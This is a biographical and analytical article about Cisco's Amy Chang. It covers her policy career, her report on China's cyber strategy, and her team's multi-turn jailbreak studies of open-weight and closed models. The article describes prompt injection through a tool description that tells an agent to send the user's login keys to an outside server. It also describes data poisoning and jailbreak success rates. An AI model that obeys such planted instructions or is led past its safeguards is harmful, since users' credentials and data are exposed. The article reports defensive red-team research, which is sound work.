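# Amy Chang, head of AI threat intelligence and security research at Cisco: career and public work

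## Amy Chang's career from Washington to Cisco

Amy Chang is Head of AI Threat Intelligence and Security Research at Cisco, an American maker of networking equipment and security software. Her team studies how people attack AI systems and builds defences for the businesses that use them. Before Cisco, she worked on China and Asia policy in Washington, led cyber intelligence teams at JPMorgan Chase and was a cybersecurity fellow at a think tank. She also served as an intelligence officer in the U.S. Navy Reserve. A different Amy Chang, who founded the software company Accompany, was once an executive vice president at Cisco, according to FPV Ventures' *Amy Chang*.

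### What her team does

The team is part of Cisco's AI Software and Platform group. Part of its work is threat intelligence, which means collecting and analysing information on who attacks systems, how and why, so that defenders can prepare. Chang (2026), in *AI Security at Cisco and Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework*, described the process in four steps at the Cisco Live conference. First, software collects reports of new threats from the internet and Cisco's internal sources. Second, the team ranks and analyses them. Third, it writes up its findings and turns them into detections, including YARA signatures, patterns that scanners use to recognise malicious files. Fourth, it releases the detections into AI Defense, the Cisco product that tests and protects customers' AI systems. The team also advises the developers of AI Defense, looks for new ways to attack AI systems and publishes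 open-source tools.

Some of the team's members are red teamers, who attack systems with the owners' permission to find weaknesses. They often target open-weight models, which are AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Jailbreaks and prompt injections come up throughout the team's work. A jailbreak is input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block. A prompt injection is instructions that an attacker places in a model's input to override those of its developer or user.

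Both matter more once the target is an AI agent, a system that can take actions through software tools as well as answer questions. Chang says an attacker tries to make a single model "say" something but tries to make an agent "do" something, and the agent may have the user's own permissions. In one of her examples, the description of a software tool contains a hidden instruction to read the user's login keys and send them to an outside server. An agent that connects to the tool may carry out the instruction.

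Chang explains the underlying weakness by comparing AI systems with conventional network equipment, Cisco's traditional business. That equipment has separate interfaces for moving data, deciding where the data goes, and configuring the equipment, each with its own rules on who may use it. An AI system handles all three through a single prompt, which is convenient but allows text that arrives as data to act as a command.

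### Education and early work

Middlebury's *Amy Chang*, her faculty page at the college where she teaches, lists an A.B. with honours in international relations from Brown University and a master's in public policy (M.P.P.) from Harvard's Kennedy School of Government, but gives no dates for either. The Harvard degree is harder to date because no profile from her Washington years mentions it, and the earliest dated source that does is an announcement from June 2023. She may have earned it before her first think-tank post or after she left Congress.

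Her early employers are easier to establish than her duties there. When the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank on defence policy, announced a promotion for her in December 2014, CNAS (2014) named five places where she had already worked:

- the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress on what trade with China means for American security
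- the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank
- the Project 2049 Institute, a smaller think tank on Asian security
- Albright Stonebridge Group, a consultancy that advises companies on foreign governments and markets
- Defense Group Inc., a defence contractor

The announcement gave no dates or job titles for any of them. A later profile, Belfer Center's *Amy Chang*, adds The Asia Group, another consultancy. That firm is missing from the 2014 list and from Jamestown Foundation's *Amy Chang*, which dates from her time in Congress. She may therefore have worked there later than at the others, though a short biography could omit a job for other reasons.

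According to her Cisco conference slides, Chang has almost two decades of experience in cybersecurity and AI security. The earliest firm date in her career is August 2014, eleven and a half years before that talk, so the remaining years must come from the undated jobs on this list. Several of those employers deal mainly with foreign policy, and it is unclear how much of her work for them concerned computer security.

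### The think tank and the House subcommittee

Chang joined CNAS in August 2014 as a research associate in its Technology and National Security Program. She studied the strategic and economic side of technology in the United States and Asia, and within months she had published a long report on China's cyber strategy. On 16 December 2014 CNAS made her its first Norman R. Augustine Research Associate. Augustine, a retired chairman of the arms maker Lockheed Martin and a former under secretary of the Army, had just left the think tank's board. CNAS created the junior but prestigious post in his honour for people it expected to become leaders.

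She held it for a few months at most. By the following summer she was working for the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, which oversees American diplomacy. The committee's report on foreign travel by its members and staff, in the Congressional Record (2015) for 18 November, lists a trip to Burma by Amy Chang from 9 to 15 August 2015. The trip cost $13,230.30, most of it for airfare. She therefore moved from CNAS to Congress between mid-December 2014 and early August 2015.

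A second travel record shows her still there the next winter. CNS Maryland's *Congressional Travel Explorer* lists her on a trip from 13 to 17 January 2016 under the office of Edward Royce, a California Republican who chaired Foreign Affairs. The database also lists committee employees under the member who leads the committee, so the entry does not necessarily mean she worked on Royce's personal staff.

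The profiles identify Chang as staff director of the Subcommittee on Asia and the Pacific, a title that neither travel record gives. Cisco shortens this to "a Staff Director in the House Foreign Affairs Committee", which is easy to misread because the full committee had its own staff director, Thomas Sheehy. The Belfer Center describes her duties as federal oversight and legislation on political, security and economic issues in the subcommittee's region. Oversight here means checking how the executive branch carries out policy, largely by questioning officials at hearings.

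The subcommittee's chairman was Matt Salmon, a Republican from Arizona. The Office of Rep. Matt Salmon's *Media Center* lists a hearing on human rights in China on 12 January 2016 and another, the next morning, on the American response to North Korea's nuclear programme. Chang's January trip began the same day. On 11 February the House Subcommittee on Asia and the Pacific (2016) heard testimony from Susan Thornton, a senior State Department official for East Asia, on relations with Taiwan. Because staff prepare such hearings but members conduct them, the official papers show little of what Chang contributed. She may also have left the staff by February, as January 2016 is the last date that ties her to the committee.

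Her next known affiliation was with the Cyber Security Project at the Belfer Center, the international-affairs research centre of the Harvard Kennedy School. It followed her House post, which the Belfer Center and *Amy Chang*, her contributor page on the national security law website Lawfare, both describe as recent, but the dates are uncertain. As an affiliate she worked on cybersecurity policy, relations between the United States and China, and American policy in Asia. She was also a fellow of the Truman National Security Project, a network for people in foreign and defence policy.

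### The Navy, a bank and an insurer

Chang served in the Navy Reserve during at least part of this civilian career. Middlebury identifies her as a former intelligence officer in the reserve, whose members normally serve part-time while holding other jobs. No profile gives the date of her commission, and those from her years at CNAS, the House and Belfer don't mention the Navy, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that she joined later. Her service seems to have ended after she moved to the R Street Institute in 2023. The think tank's *Amy Chang*, written after she arrived, describes her as still serving, while Middlebury and Cisco both use the past tense. However, R Street's announcement of her arrival lists the Navy among her previous jobs.

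At JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, her work turned from policy to daily defence. Her title, Executive Director for Global Cybersecurity Operations, was a senior rank that many of the bank's employees hold, not a board seat. She led teams that gathered and analysed intelligence on cyber attackers and passed it to the bank's executives. According to Middlebury, the firm they protected had more than 250,000 employees.

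Chang helped to develop what her profiles call an intelligence-driven framework for the bank's security. Under such a framework, a defender with limited time and money starts from what real attackers are doing and guards first against the methods most likely to reach the firm. She also worked with other banks, government agencies and the intelligence services on how to share information about threats. Banks tend to face the same attackers, so a warning from one can help another prevent an attack, but only if both are willing to talk and describe the attack in terms the other understands. The routine she presented at Cisco in 2026, from collection to ranking to detection, applies much the same method to AI.

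After JPMorgan, Chang became Director of Security and Product at Resilience, which sells cyber insurance that comes with security advice. None of her profiles gives dates for her time at either company. Only R Street's profile names Resilience, and it places the job immediately before her move to the think tank.

On 13 June 2023 the R Street Institute (2023) announced that Chang had joined its Cybersecurity and Emerging Threats team as a senior fellow. R Street, founded in 2012, is a nonprofit policy organisation that argues for free markets and limited, effective government. Brandon Pugh, who directed the team, cited her leadership roles in industry, Congress and the military. She began to publish on attacks against AI systems while at R Street. How long she stayed there is not on record.

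### Robust Intelligence and the move to Cisco

While Chang was moving from policy to AI security, Cisco was entering the field by buying a startup. On 26 August 2024 it announced that it would acquire Robust Intelligence, which protected AI models from development through to everyday use. SiliconANGLE's *Cisco snaps up AI model and data security startup Robust Intelligence* (2024) reported that Cisco did not disclose the price and had invested in the startup a couple of years earlier. Cisco had completed the purchase by 24 September 2024, when it updated its announcement, *Fortifying the Future of Security for AI* (2024).

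Robust Intelligence's two main products were automated testing, which probed a model for weaknesses before a company deployed it, and an "AI firewall". CX Today's *Cisco to Acquire Robust Intelligence, the AI-Focused Security Startup* explains that the firewall examined all of a model's inputs and outputs to stop attacks as they happened. Its targets included jailbreaks, prompt injections and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. Cisco planned to build this technology into its existing security and networking products to inspect customers' AI traffic as it passed through them.

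Chang does not appear to have come to Cisco with the startup Robust Intelligence, as some of her colleagues did. Cisco's *Hyrum Anderson* identifies Anderson, a director of security and AI engineering who has written with Chang, as the startup's former chief technology officer. Chang's own page on the same website lists JPMorgan, the House committee and the Navy, but not Robust Intelligence, and Middlebury does not mention it either. Stronger evidence comes from her conference slides, where she lists her former workplaces as JPMorgan Chase, the House of Representatives, the Navy and "startups". On the next slide, she includes Robust Intelligence among the companies where members of the wider AI security team had worked.

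This makes it more likely that Cisco hired her separately, but doesn't prove it. Resilience is only one of the "startups", so Robust Intelligence could be another. Fifteen months passed between her arrival at R Street and the completion of the purchase, and she could have spent some of them at Robust Intelligence. Evidence that she was still at R Street after September 2024 would rule this out.

Cisco gives no starting date for her. She had joined by February 2026, when she spoke at Cisco Live, and probably by late 2025, because her author page at Cisco includes an article that draws on the company's 2025 survey of how ready businesses are for AI. A job advertisement from May 2025, preserved in Expoint's *Cisco Senior Threat Intelligence Researcher* (2025), may be evidence that she was there even earlier. Cisco wanted a researcher in San Francisco to work with its "Director and Tech Lead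 of AI Threat Intelligence" and help build a group researching threats to AI. Chang lived in the Bay Area while at R Street, and the description resembles her later job. But the advertisement names nobody, and the title could belong to someone else, or even to two people.

If that director was Chang, her title has expanded along with her team. The advertisement mentions only threat intelligence. In the February 2026 slides, the team is called "AI Threat and Security Research", and Chang gives no title for herself. At the end of June, KBI.Media's podcast *From Cisco Live 2026 Las Vegas* (2026) introduced her as Head of AI Threat Intelligence and Security Research. TFiR's *How to Secure AI Agents, MCP Servers, and LLM Supply Chains*, an interview about Cisco's 2026 report on the state of AI security, uses the same title, as does Cisco's current profile.

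Alongside her job at Cisco, Chang teaches a master's course on cybersecurity and emerging threats at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, Middlebury College's graduate school in California. Cisco calls her adjunct faculty, and Middlebury calls her affiliate faculty in its M.S. in Cybersecurity. Neither says when she started. Middlebury describes her interest as "bridging the divide between policymakers and technologists", and her earliest published work is about policy.

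## Her writing on China's cyber strategy and on attacks against AI

In December 2014, four months after joining CNAS, Chang published *Warring State*, a report on why the Chinese government hacks, censors and negotiates over the internet as it does. Chang (2014) argued that Western analysts had described many Chinese intrusions but had rarely connected them to the government's wider aims. In her view, China's activity on computer networks serves what the Chinese Communist Party needs to stay in power: economic growth, order at home, control of the territory it claims and a modern military. She thought the motives were mostly domestic, while many Americans saw the intrusions as aimed specifically at the United States. She therefore expected American pressure to achieve little if it ignored what the party feared at home.

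Chang worked from newspapers, speeches and government statements in Chinese and English. She also interviewed U.S. officials, policymakers, analysts and scholars, but lists no Chinese officials. Joseph Nye, the Harvard political scientist, wrote the foreword. He had advised her since the report was only an idea, more than a year earlier, before she joined CNAS. Nye taught at the Kennedy School, where Chang earned her master's degree, and she may have begun the project as a student there.

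### The argument of *Warring State*

Chang divides China's motives into economic, political and military ones. In support, she cites James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, who had already told senators in January 2014 that China's cyber operations reflected its leaders' priorities of growth, political stability and military preparedness. She added detail from Chinese sources and the claim that the party's survival underlies all three motives.

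Her main economic example is industrial espionage. In February 2013 the American security company Mandiant accused Unit 61398, a Chinese military unit in Shanghai, of large-scale theft from American targets. Mandiant counted at least 141 victims and hundreds of terabytes of stolen data. The victims' industries included four of the seven that China's five-year plan had identified as strategic. Chang reasoned that stolen research and trade secrets help Chinese companies compete, which supports the growth the party depends on. She expected the theft to continue as long as it carried little risk. Sanctions might raise the risk, but they would also hurt the American economy.

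The political motive is control of information. During the Hong Kong protests of autumn 2014, malware called Xsser mRAT copied messages, passwords, call records and locations from infected phones. Chang attributes it to China and concludes that Beijing wanted to understand and manage the protests. She ascribes everyday censorship to the same motive. Beijing's police reported deleting 17 million "illegal" online messages in three years.

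On the military side, Chang traces China's interest to the Gulf War, when American forces showed what advanced technology could do in battle. Among her examples is the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, from the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, which has a section on network reconnaissance, attack, defence and deterrence. She also connects the military motive to the party, because the People's Liberation Army (PLA) belongs to the party, not the state, and its first mission is to help the party keep its position.

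Part of Chang's report compares American and Chinese terms for security. American officials use "cybersecurity" to mean the protection of electronic information and communications. Chinese official writing rarely uses an equivalent of "cyber". Its term for the protection of digital networks is "network security" (*wangluo anquan*), which is part of the broader "information security" (*xinxi anquan*). The broader term also covers the content that networks carry, so a government that defines security this way can treat online criticism as a threat, much like a virus. American and Chinese diplomats may therefore both say they want a secure internet but disagree about whether that includes censorship.

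Chang checked the difference by searching a database of Chinese journals, where "cyber" terms were rare compared with those built on "network" and "information". She also took the growing number of articles between 2009 and 2013 as a sign of the leadership's priorities. This is weaker evidence, because Chinese academic publishing as a whole was expanding in those years. She gives the growth as 40 to 277 percent, depending on the term, but her counts for the fastest-growing term, 2,514 and 6,971 articles, amount to a rise of 177 percent.

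Chang's chart of the bodies involved in China's cyber strategy includes party groups, ministries, military departments, state-owned companies and universities. The State Informatization Leading Group, which was meant to guide policy, did not meet between 2008 and January 2014. One of its subgroups, on network security, disbanded in 2008 and re-formed in 2009, with no public record of meetings after that. Xi Jinping, who became party leader in 2012, made himself head of two new bodies in 2013 and 2014. Chang took this as evidence that he cared about the subject, but she still considered the strategy's implementation fragmented, with agencies competing for resources and influence.

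### How well the argument holds up

The speeches and policy documents Chang cites are good evidence of what a government calls important, which words it uses and whom it puts in charge, but poor evidence of why somebody ordered a particular intrusion, especially when the government denies all hacking. For the intrusions, Chang relied on American officials and security companies and inferred the motive from the choice of victims. The overlap between the victims Mandiant identified and the five-year plan fits her explanation, but it would also fit hackers who simply knew what Chinese companies would pay for.

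Joe McReynolds, an analyst whom Chang thanks in her report, gave another reason why military writings are difficult to use. He warned in *China Brief* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, McReynolds and colleagues, 2015) that PLA officers who theorise grandly about information warfare often speak only for themselves. He trusted *The Science of Military Strategy* more because dozens of senior authors had spent years agreeing on the text. In the new edition they acknowledged, for the first time from the Chinese side, that China had forces for attacking networks, including some in civilian ministries. Public documents can therefore sometimes reveal what official spokesmen deny. But a book on strategy records what officers think the army should do, and Chang says it is unclear how closely the army follows it.

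Her thesis is also hard to disprove. Chang counts whatever "directly or indirectly" supports party rule, which would include almost any policy that makes a country richer, calmer or stronger, and most governments want those things. The thesis is more informative where the party's interests differ from the country's, as when censorship protects the party but makes it harder for Chinese companies to do business abroad.

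Chang forecast that China's behaviour would not change in the foreseeable future without a major shift in politics or incentives. She based this partly on China's reaction to earlier American moves. When the Justice Department charged five PLA officers with economic espionage in May 2014, China suspended a joint working group on cyber issues, banned Windows 8 from government computers and ordered state-owned companies to cut ties with American consultancies, but it did not stop the espionage.

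Less than a year later, in September 2015, Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The agreement, the first test of her analysis, went further than Chang had led her readers to expect, although the earlier American threat of sanctions was the kind of change in incentives she had allowed for.

Over the longer run, she was right that the hacking would continue. In March 2024, American prosecutors charged seven Chinese nationals over a campaign that had lasted about 14 years. The case came up in *Amy Chang on squaring cyber policy with real-world threats*, her interview on the cybersecurity podcast WE'RE IN! But her forecast was unlikely to fail, because she left room for exceptions and didn't say how large a shift would count against it.

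Better evidence about motives came in February 2024, when someone leaked internal files from I-Soon, a Chinese company that hacks for government clients. KrebsOnSecurity's *New Leak Shows Business Side of China's APT Menace* (2024) called the leak a rare find for Western researchers because China's internet controls can stop data from leaving the country. PBS's *Leaked hacking files show Chinese spying on citizens and foreigners alike* (2024) reported that the apparent targets of I-Soon's tools included dissidents and ethnic groups in places such as Hong Kong and Xinjiang, which supports the political motive Chang described. The party's wish to stay in power may explain why agencies bought I-Soon's services, but the company also had a commercial motive, as the files include sales material aimed at winning customers.

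### The Jamestown article

Chang had promised a second paper for early 2015, with recommendations on how the United States should respond, but it may never have appeared. She had left CNAS by the time she wrote about the subject again that April, and she referred readers only to *Warring State*. She signed the new article as staff director of the House subcommittee, so she had moved to Congress by 17 April 2015, several months before her first recorded trip for the committee.

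The article and McReynolds's appeared in the same issue of *China Brief*, the Jamestown Foundation's journal. Its title, "China's Maodun", uses the Chinese word for contradiction. The party wants people online because the internet helps the economy, but it fears what they may read and write. China already had 649 million internet users, the most of any country, and nearly half its population was still offline.

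Chang described how the government kept control as the number grew. Its system of filters, the Great Firewall, blocks content the authorities consider harmful. It also made Facebook, Twitter and similar services almost unreachable, so people turned to WeChat, a Chinese app that combines many of their functions and is easy for the government to control. Two proposals would have extended this control to foreign technology companies. New rules for banks would have required their suppliers to file source code with the regulator and hand over intellectual property rights to Chinese institutions. A draft anti-terrorism law would have required companies to give the government their encryption keys and store users' data in China.

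Chang repeated her forecast in a publication by Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues, and also considered the strategy's possible drawbacks for China. Censoring a larger population would take better methods or much more money. Companies with limited access to foreign information might struggle in foreign markets. Cybersecurity within China was also weak, partly because so many people used pirated software. She also doubted that many other countries would accept "internet sovereignty", China's term for a state's right to control the internet within its borders.

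### Cyber policy before the 2024 election

By the time of the WE'RE IN! interview, Chang was at R Street, and the leaked I-Soon files gave her new support for what she had written about fragmentation ten years earlier. She objected to the common picture of China as an "impenetrable hacking machine", which she thought Beijing used to its own advantage. I-Soon's chat logs showed people with bosses, dull tasks and complaints about pay. R Street Institute's *What to Think About the I-Soon Chinese Hacker Contractor Leak*, which the podcast's host credited to her, also makes the point that China is not a single actor.

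The files also offered evidence on whether public accusations deter hackers. Chang thought indictments could limit a hacker's travel and income, embarrass the agency responsible and discourage recruits. But I-Soon's founders seem to have been drinking companions of people from another contractor, Chengdu 404, whom American prosecutors charged in 2020. Chang recalled that indictments even appeared in marketing material as proof that a company's work was good enough to worry a foreign government.

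The interview took place while Joe Biden was still running for re-election against Donald Trump. Chang expected a Trump win to bring less international cooperation on cybersecurity, continued pressure on China over economic espionage and less trust among allies. She also expected him to be more willing to use offensive cyber operations, with less thought about the consequences. From Biden she expected further investment in defences and better sharing of information about threats. These forecasts mostly extend what each president had already done. She thought both parties still agreed on the need for better security, but that election security had become partisan.

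She was wary of "speaking a conflict into existence" by treating a Chinese invasion of Taiwan as inevitable, but she still advised companies to plan for one. A cyberattack on a Taiwanese military base's power supply might also cut power to a hospital, and supply chain disruption could affect firms far from the fighting.

### Attacks on AI systems

AI had become a large part of Chang's work at R Street. The think tank had brought together 15 people from academia, civil society, industry and Congress for monthly meetings on AI and cybersecurity. They discussed how AI could help defenders and how attackers might target AI systems. When the podcast's host asked whether AI would help security more than harm it, Chang said it could go either way.

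Chang and Mumtaz Fatima, a research assistant at R Street, wrote a paper to explain attacks on AI models to policymakers. The technical name for the subject is adversarial machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) later set out the U.S. government's terminology for it. Hyrum Anderson, Chang's colleague at Cisco, was one of its co-authors.

Chang and Fatima covered two main kinds of attack, query-based attacks and data poisoning. In a query-based attack, the attacker sends a model many inputs and studies its outputs for errors to exploit or clues to how it works. According to R Street Institute's *Harnessing AI's Potential*, an article based on the working group's discussions, a data poisoning attack can corrupt the data during the model's initial training or later, when developers adapt it to a particular task. Damage from the initial training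 is harder to repair.

In the WE'RE IN! interview, Chang listed data leaks, wrong medical diagnoses and manipulated financial markets among the possible results. If an attacker mislabels the scans used to train a model to recognise tumours, the model may later miss one in a patient. An attacker who knows how a trading model reacts to certain data could feed it false signals and profit from its trades. Chang presented these results as possibilities and did not estimate how likely they were.

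The paper shows that Chang was interested in attacks on AI models by mid-2024, before Cisco announced that it would buy Robust Intelligence. But it was policy work and included no original experiments, and Chang called Fatima "the brains behind this article", so it is weak evidence of how much technical knowledge Chang had then.

Their recommendations were broad. They wanted developers to build security into products from the start, an approach called "secure by design." They also pointed to existing guidance such as the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology, and wanted policymakers to support new companies that could challenge the largest AI firms.

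The proposal on competition fits R Street's free-market outlook, but its effect on security is uncertain. Customers with more choice could leave a company with poor protections, if they could judge those protections. Competition can also push companies to release products before testing them properly, and R Street itself names "the pressure for early market entry" as something to balance against AI security.

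## Her team's tests of how well AI models resist attack

At Cisco, Chang moved from explaining attacks on AI models to measuring how often they succeed. She has co-written two studies in which her team attacked large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Both studies use the attack success rate, which is the share of attempted attacks that obtain output a model's safeguards should block. A single-turn attack is one message, while a multi-turn attack continues over a conversation, so the attacker can adapt to the model's replies.

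The rate depends on what counts as one attempt. Cisco's researchers have counted forbidden requests in one study, whole conversations in another and individual attacks within conversations in a third, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

### Who tested DeepSeek R1

In a widely reported Cisco test from January 2025, R1, a new model from the Chinese startup DeepSeek, blocked none of the harmful requests it was given. The test does not appear to be Chang's work. Cisco credited six researchers from the University of Pennsylvania and Robust Intelligence, a startup Cisco had bought: Yaron Singer, Amin Karbasi, Paul Kassianik, Mahdi Sabbaghi, Hamed Hassani and George Pappas. The company's threat roundup for February, Cisco (2025), credits the same two institutions.

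A later Cisco announcement attributes the work to the "Cisco AI security research team", a name easily confused with that of the team Chang now leads. The file name of her portrait beside *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic’s Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming* (2026), a Cisco article she wrote with Varakantam, includes the date 12 February 2025, so she may already have worked at Cisco when the test came out. But she does not seem to have commented publicly on the R1 result.

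The researchers drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful tasks for testing models. For each request, a program searched for a jailbreak that would make the model comply, and people helped verify the results. A model could refuse several versions of a request and still fail if the program found one that worked, so the test was harder to pass than Fortune (2025) made it sound when it described the requests as 50 common "jailbreak" prompts.

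R1 failed on all 50 requests, while OpenAI's o1-preview failed on 13 (26%). The other models failed on 36% to 96%, according to SecurityWeek. TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* identifies the model at 96% as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. It failed on 48 requests, two fewer than R1.

Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheaper training methods might have damaged R1's safeguards. The Llama result casts doubt on this, because Meta's model did almost as badly and wasn't known for cheap training. The test also compared finished models, so it could not isolate the effect of any training method. A later model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, still had weak safeguards. In *Security Stress Test*, the AI safety group FAR.AI reported attack success rates of 98% to 100% against it.

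### Eight open-weight models

Chang was lead author of the next study, *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, November 2025). It compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks on eight open-weight models, including a different DeepSeek model, v3.1.

For the single-turn test, the team sent each model 1,024 prompts drawn at random from a private Cisco database. For the multi-turn test, it defined 96 harmful aims and five conversational strategies. It used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to write the attacker's messages and judge whether each attack had achieved its aim. The conversations averaged five to ten turns.

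The last column below divides each model's multi-turn rate by its single-turn rate. For DeepSeek v3.1, 79.65 divided by 18.07 is about 4.4.

| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 21.97% | 92.78% | 4.2 |
| Meta Llama 3.3-70B | 16.70% | 87.02% | 5.2 |
| Alibaba Qwen3-32B | 12.70% | 86.18% | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% | 4.4 |
| Microsoft Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% | 8.5 |
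| Zhipu AI GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% | 6.5 |
| OpenAI GPT-OSS-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% | 6.2 |
| Google Gemma 3-1B | 15.33% | 25.86% | 1.7 |
| Average | 13.11% | 64.21% | 4.9 |

The paper describes the increase as twofold to tenfold, but the ratios in its table run from 1.7 to 8.5. A high ratio doesn't necessarily mean a weak model. Phi-4 has the highest ratio because it blocked nearly all the single prompts, yet it failed far less often in conversation than Mistral Large-2.

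VentureBeat made the increase look larger still by reporting that success rates "climb from 13% to 92%", which compares the average single-turn rate with the multi-turn rate of the worst model. The average rose from 13% to 64%, and Mistral's rate from 22% to 93%. VentureBeat gave the correct multi-turn average further down in the article.

Part of the increase may come from giving the attacker more chances. If each message succeeded independently at the average single-turn rate of 13.11%, the chance that at least one of five messages worked would be 1 − 0.8689⁵, or about 50%. With ten messages it would be about 75%. The measured average of 64% lies between the two. Assuming independence overstates the effect of repetition, because a model that refuses a request once will often refuse it again.

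Some models don't fit this explanation. The same calculation for Qwen3 gives 49% to 74%, but its measured rate was 86%, so the conversations probably did more than add more attempts. For Gemma, the calculation gives 56% to 81%, far above the measured 26%. The single prompts and the 96 aims were also different sets of requests, and one set may have been harder to refuse.

Chang and her colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can retry a single prompt until it works. They propose sending the same prompts three and five times in future research to help separate the effect of repetition from that of conversation. Chang has also defended multi-turn tests as more realistic. "Real adversaries won't stop at the first refusal," she told Help Net Security in *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*. This is a good reason to measure what a persistent attacker can achieve,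 but it doesn't establish the paper's explanation that models fail to maintain their safeguards over a long dialogue.

The number of conversations is also unclear. The reported figure is 499 "across all models", but pairing 96 aims with five strategies takes 480 conversations for one model and 3,840 for eight. If 499 is the total, each model had about 62 conversations, and a rate near 50% has a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points. The difference between Phi-4 and GLM-4.5-Air could then be due to chance. If 499 is the number for each model, the margin is about four points.

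Using GPT-3.5 Turbo as both attacker and judge adds another uncertainty. The team says this made the assessment objective and consistent, but warns that the judge may have counted some failed attacks as successes and missed some successful ones. A stronger attacker might have succeeded more often, and a stricter judge might have counted fewer successes. The team compares its GPT-OSS-20b results with OpenAI's tests, in which the model refused 96% to 98% of jailbreak attempts. Cisco's single-turn figure of about 94% is close to that, but the comparison does little to confirm the multi-turn rates.

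Chang and her co-authors attribute the differences between models largely to their developers' priorities. Meta expects the companies that build on Llama to add their own protections, and Mistral states that Large-2 has no moderation mechanisms. Google emphasises safety in its documentation for Gemma, which had the smallest gap between the two tests.

Gemma's size could also explain its result, since it has about one billion parameters and the Llama model has 70 billion. A very small model may fail to produce what an attacker wants because it cannot follow a long exchange or lacks the knowledge. Gemma also did worse on single prompts than four of the other models, which would be surprising if Google's attention to safety explained its performance. The authors leave the effect of size to future work and suggest comparing large and small models from the same family.

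Cisco has a commercial interest in the results. The team ran the tests with AI Validation, the part of AI Defense that checks models for weaknesses, and the paper's stated aims include showing "the value of professional AI security solutions". By November 2026 Chang and Varakantam were promoting an expanded version of the product's testing service. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but outsiders cannot rerun the single-turn test without Cisco's prompts. There is a reasonable case for keeping them secret, since publishing prompts that work would help attackers.

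Cisco also has some interest in the success of open-weight models because it releases its own, Foundation-Sec-8B, for cybersecurity work. The study did not include that model. Chang and her co-authors say they want developers and users to take more care over the security of open models, but do not want to discourage their development.

### Fifteen closed models

The open-weight study did not show whether closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, would do better. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), published on 27 May, reported tests of 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. The team sent each model 2,006 single prompts, about twice as many as in the first study. It also made 6,986 multi-turn attacks across 1,456 conversations.

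Single-turn success ranged from 2.19% to 64.91%, and multi-turn success from 7.89% to 88.30%. The two tests ranked the models differently, as these nine results show:

| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
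| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and the non-reasoning version of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had almost identical single-turn rates. In multi-turn conversations, Nova 2 Lite had the lowest rate of all 15 models and Grok the highest. A company that looked only at single-turn scores would have considered them about equally secure.

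This is stronger evidence than the average increase in the first study, because extra attempts alone would not make one model better and another much worse. All three Nova models resisted attacks better in conversation than on single prompts. Conley and Chang do not explain why. Amazon may have trained the models to recognise attacks that develop gradually, or the single-turn prompts may have exploited a weakness that the conversations did not.

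In February 2026, Chang said in Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* (2026) that jailbreak success rates were "still valid indicators" and that companies could measure multi-turn resilience separately. By May, she was telling the same outlet that single-turn scores described "scenarios that attackers don't use". The Nova results fit her earlier position better, because attackers would have more success against Nova Micro with single prompts, and a buyer who checked only its multi-turn score would miss that.

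The new rates are not comparable with those for open-weight models because the authors counted each conversation as one success or failure in the first study, but counted each attack separately in the second, which averaged about 4.8 attacks per conversation. If five attacks in a conversation fail and a sixth succeeds, the first method gives a success rate of 100% and the second about 17%. Counting attacks separately makes the comparison with single prompts fairer, but it understates how often a persistent attacker eventually succeeds. At Nova 2 Lite's rate of 7.89% per attack, an attacker would have about a one-in-three chance of succeeding at least once in a typical conversation if the attacks were independent.

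The difference between Grok's two settings is easier to interpret than differences between companies, because both settings use the same underlying model. Multi-turn attacks succeeded 88.30% of the time with reasoning off, and 43.47% of the time when the model worked through a problem before answering. Conley and Chang argue that developers should disclose such effects, since customers may otherwise choose a faster or cheaper setting without knowing that it is less secure.

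The first study left open whether Gemma did well partly because it was small, and OpenAI's results fit that possibility. The smaller versions of GPT-5.4, Mini and Nano, had multi-turn rates of 12.18% and 12.61%, about half that of the full model. But OpenAI may also have trained the versions differently, and Amazon's Nova Micro did no better than Nova Lite.

Small differences in rank mean little. With about 466 multi-turn attacks per model, a rate near 12% has a margin of error of about three percentage points, and possibly more because attacks in the same conversation are related. Four of the five Claude models, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano all have rates between 11% and 14%. The authors caution against reading much into such gaps.

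They also chose many of the prompts for their effectiveness, so the rates do not estimate how often attacks succeed in everyday use. They reused success labels from Cisco's earlier testing without judging the responses again, and do not say how much of the labelling was done by people. The study is therefore better evidence of how the models compare under Cisco's test than of the absolute risk of using any of them.

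In its article on the study, Cisco called multi-turn vulnerability "a structural property of the current frontier", regardless of the developer's priorities. Chang said in Network World's *Cisco research finds standard AI safety benchmarks miss the real threat* (2026) that language models are probabilistic systems that predict the next piece of text, and that testing before release therefore cannot rule out every unwanted output.

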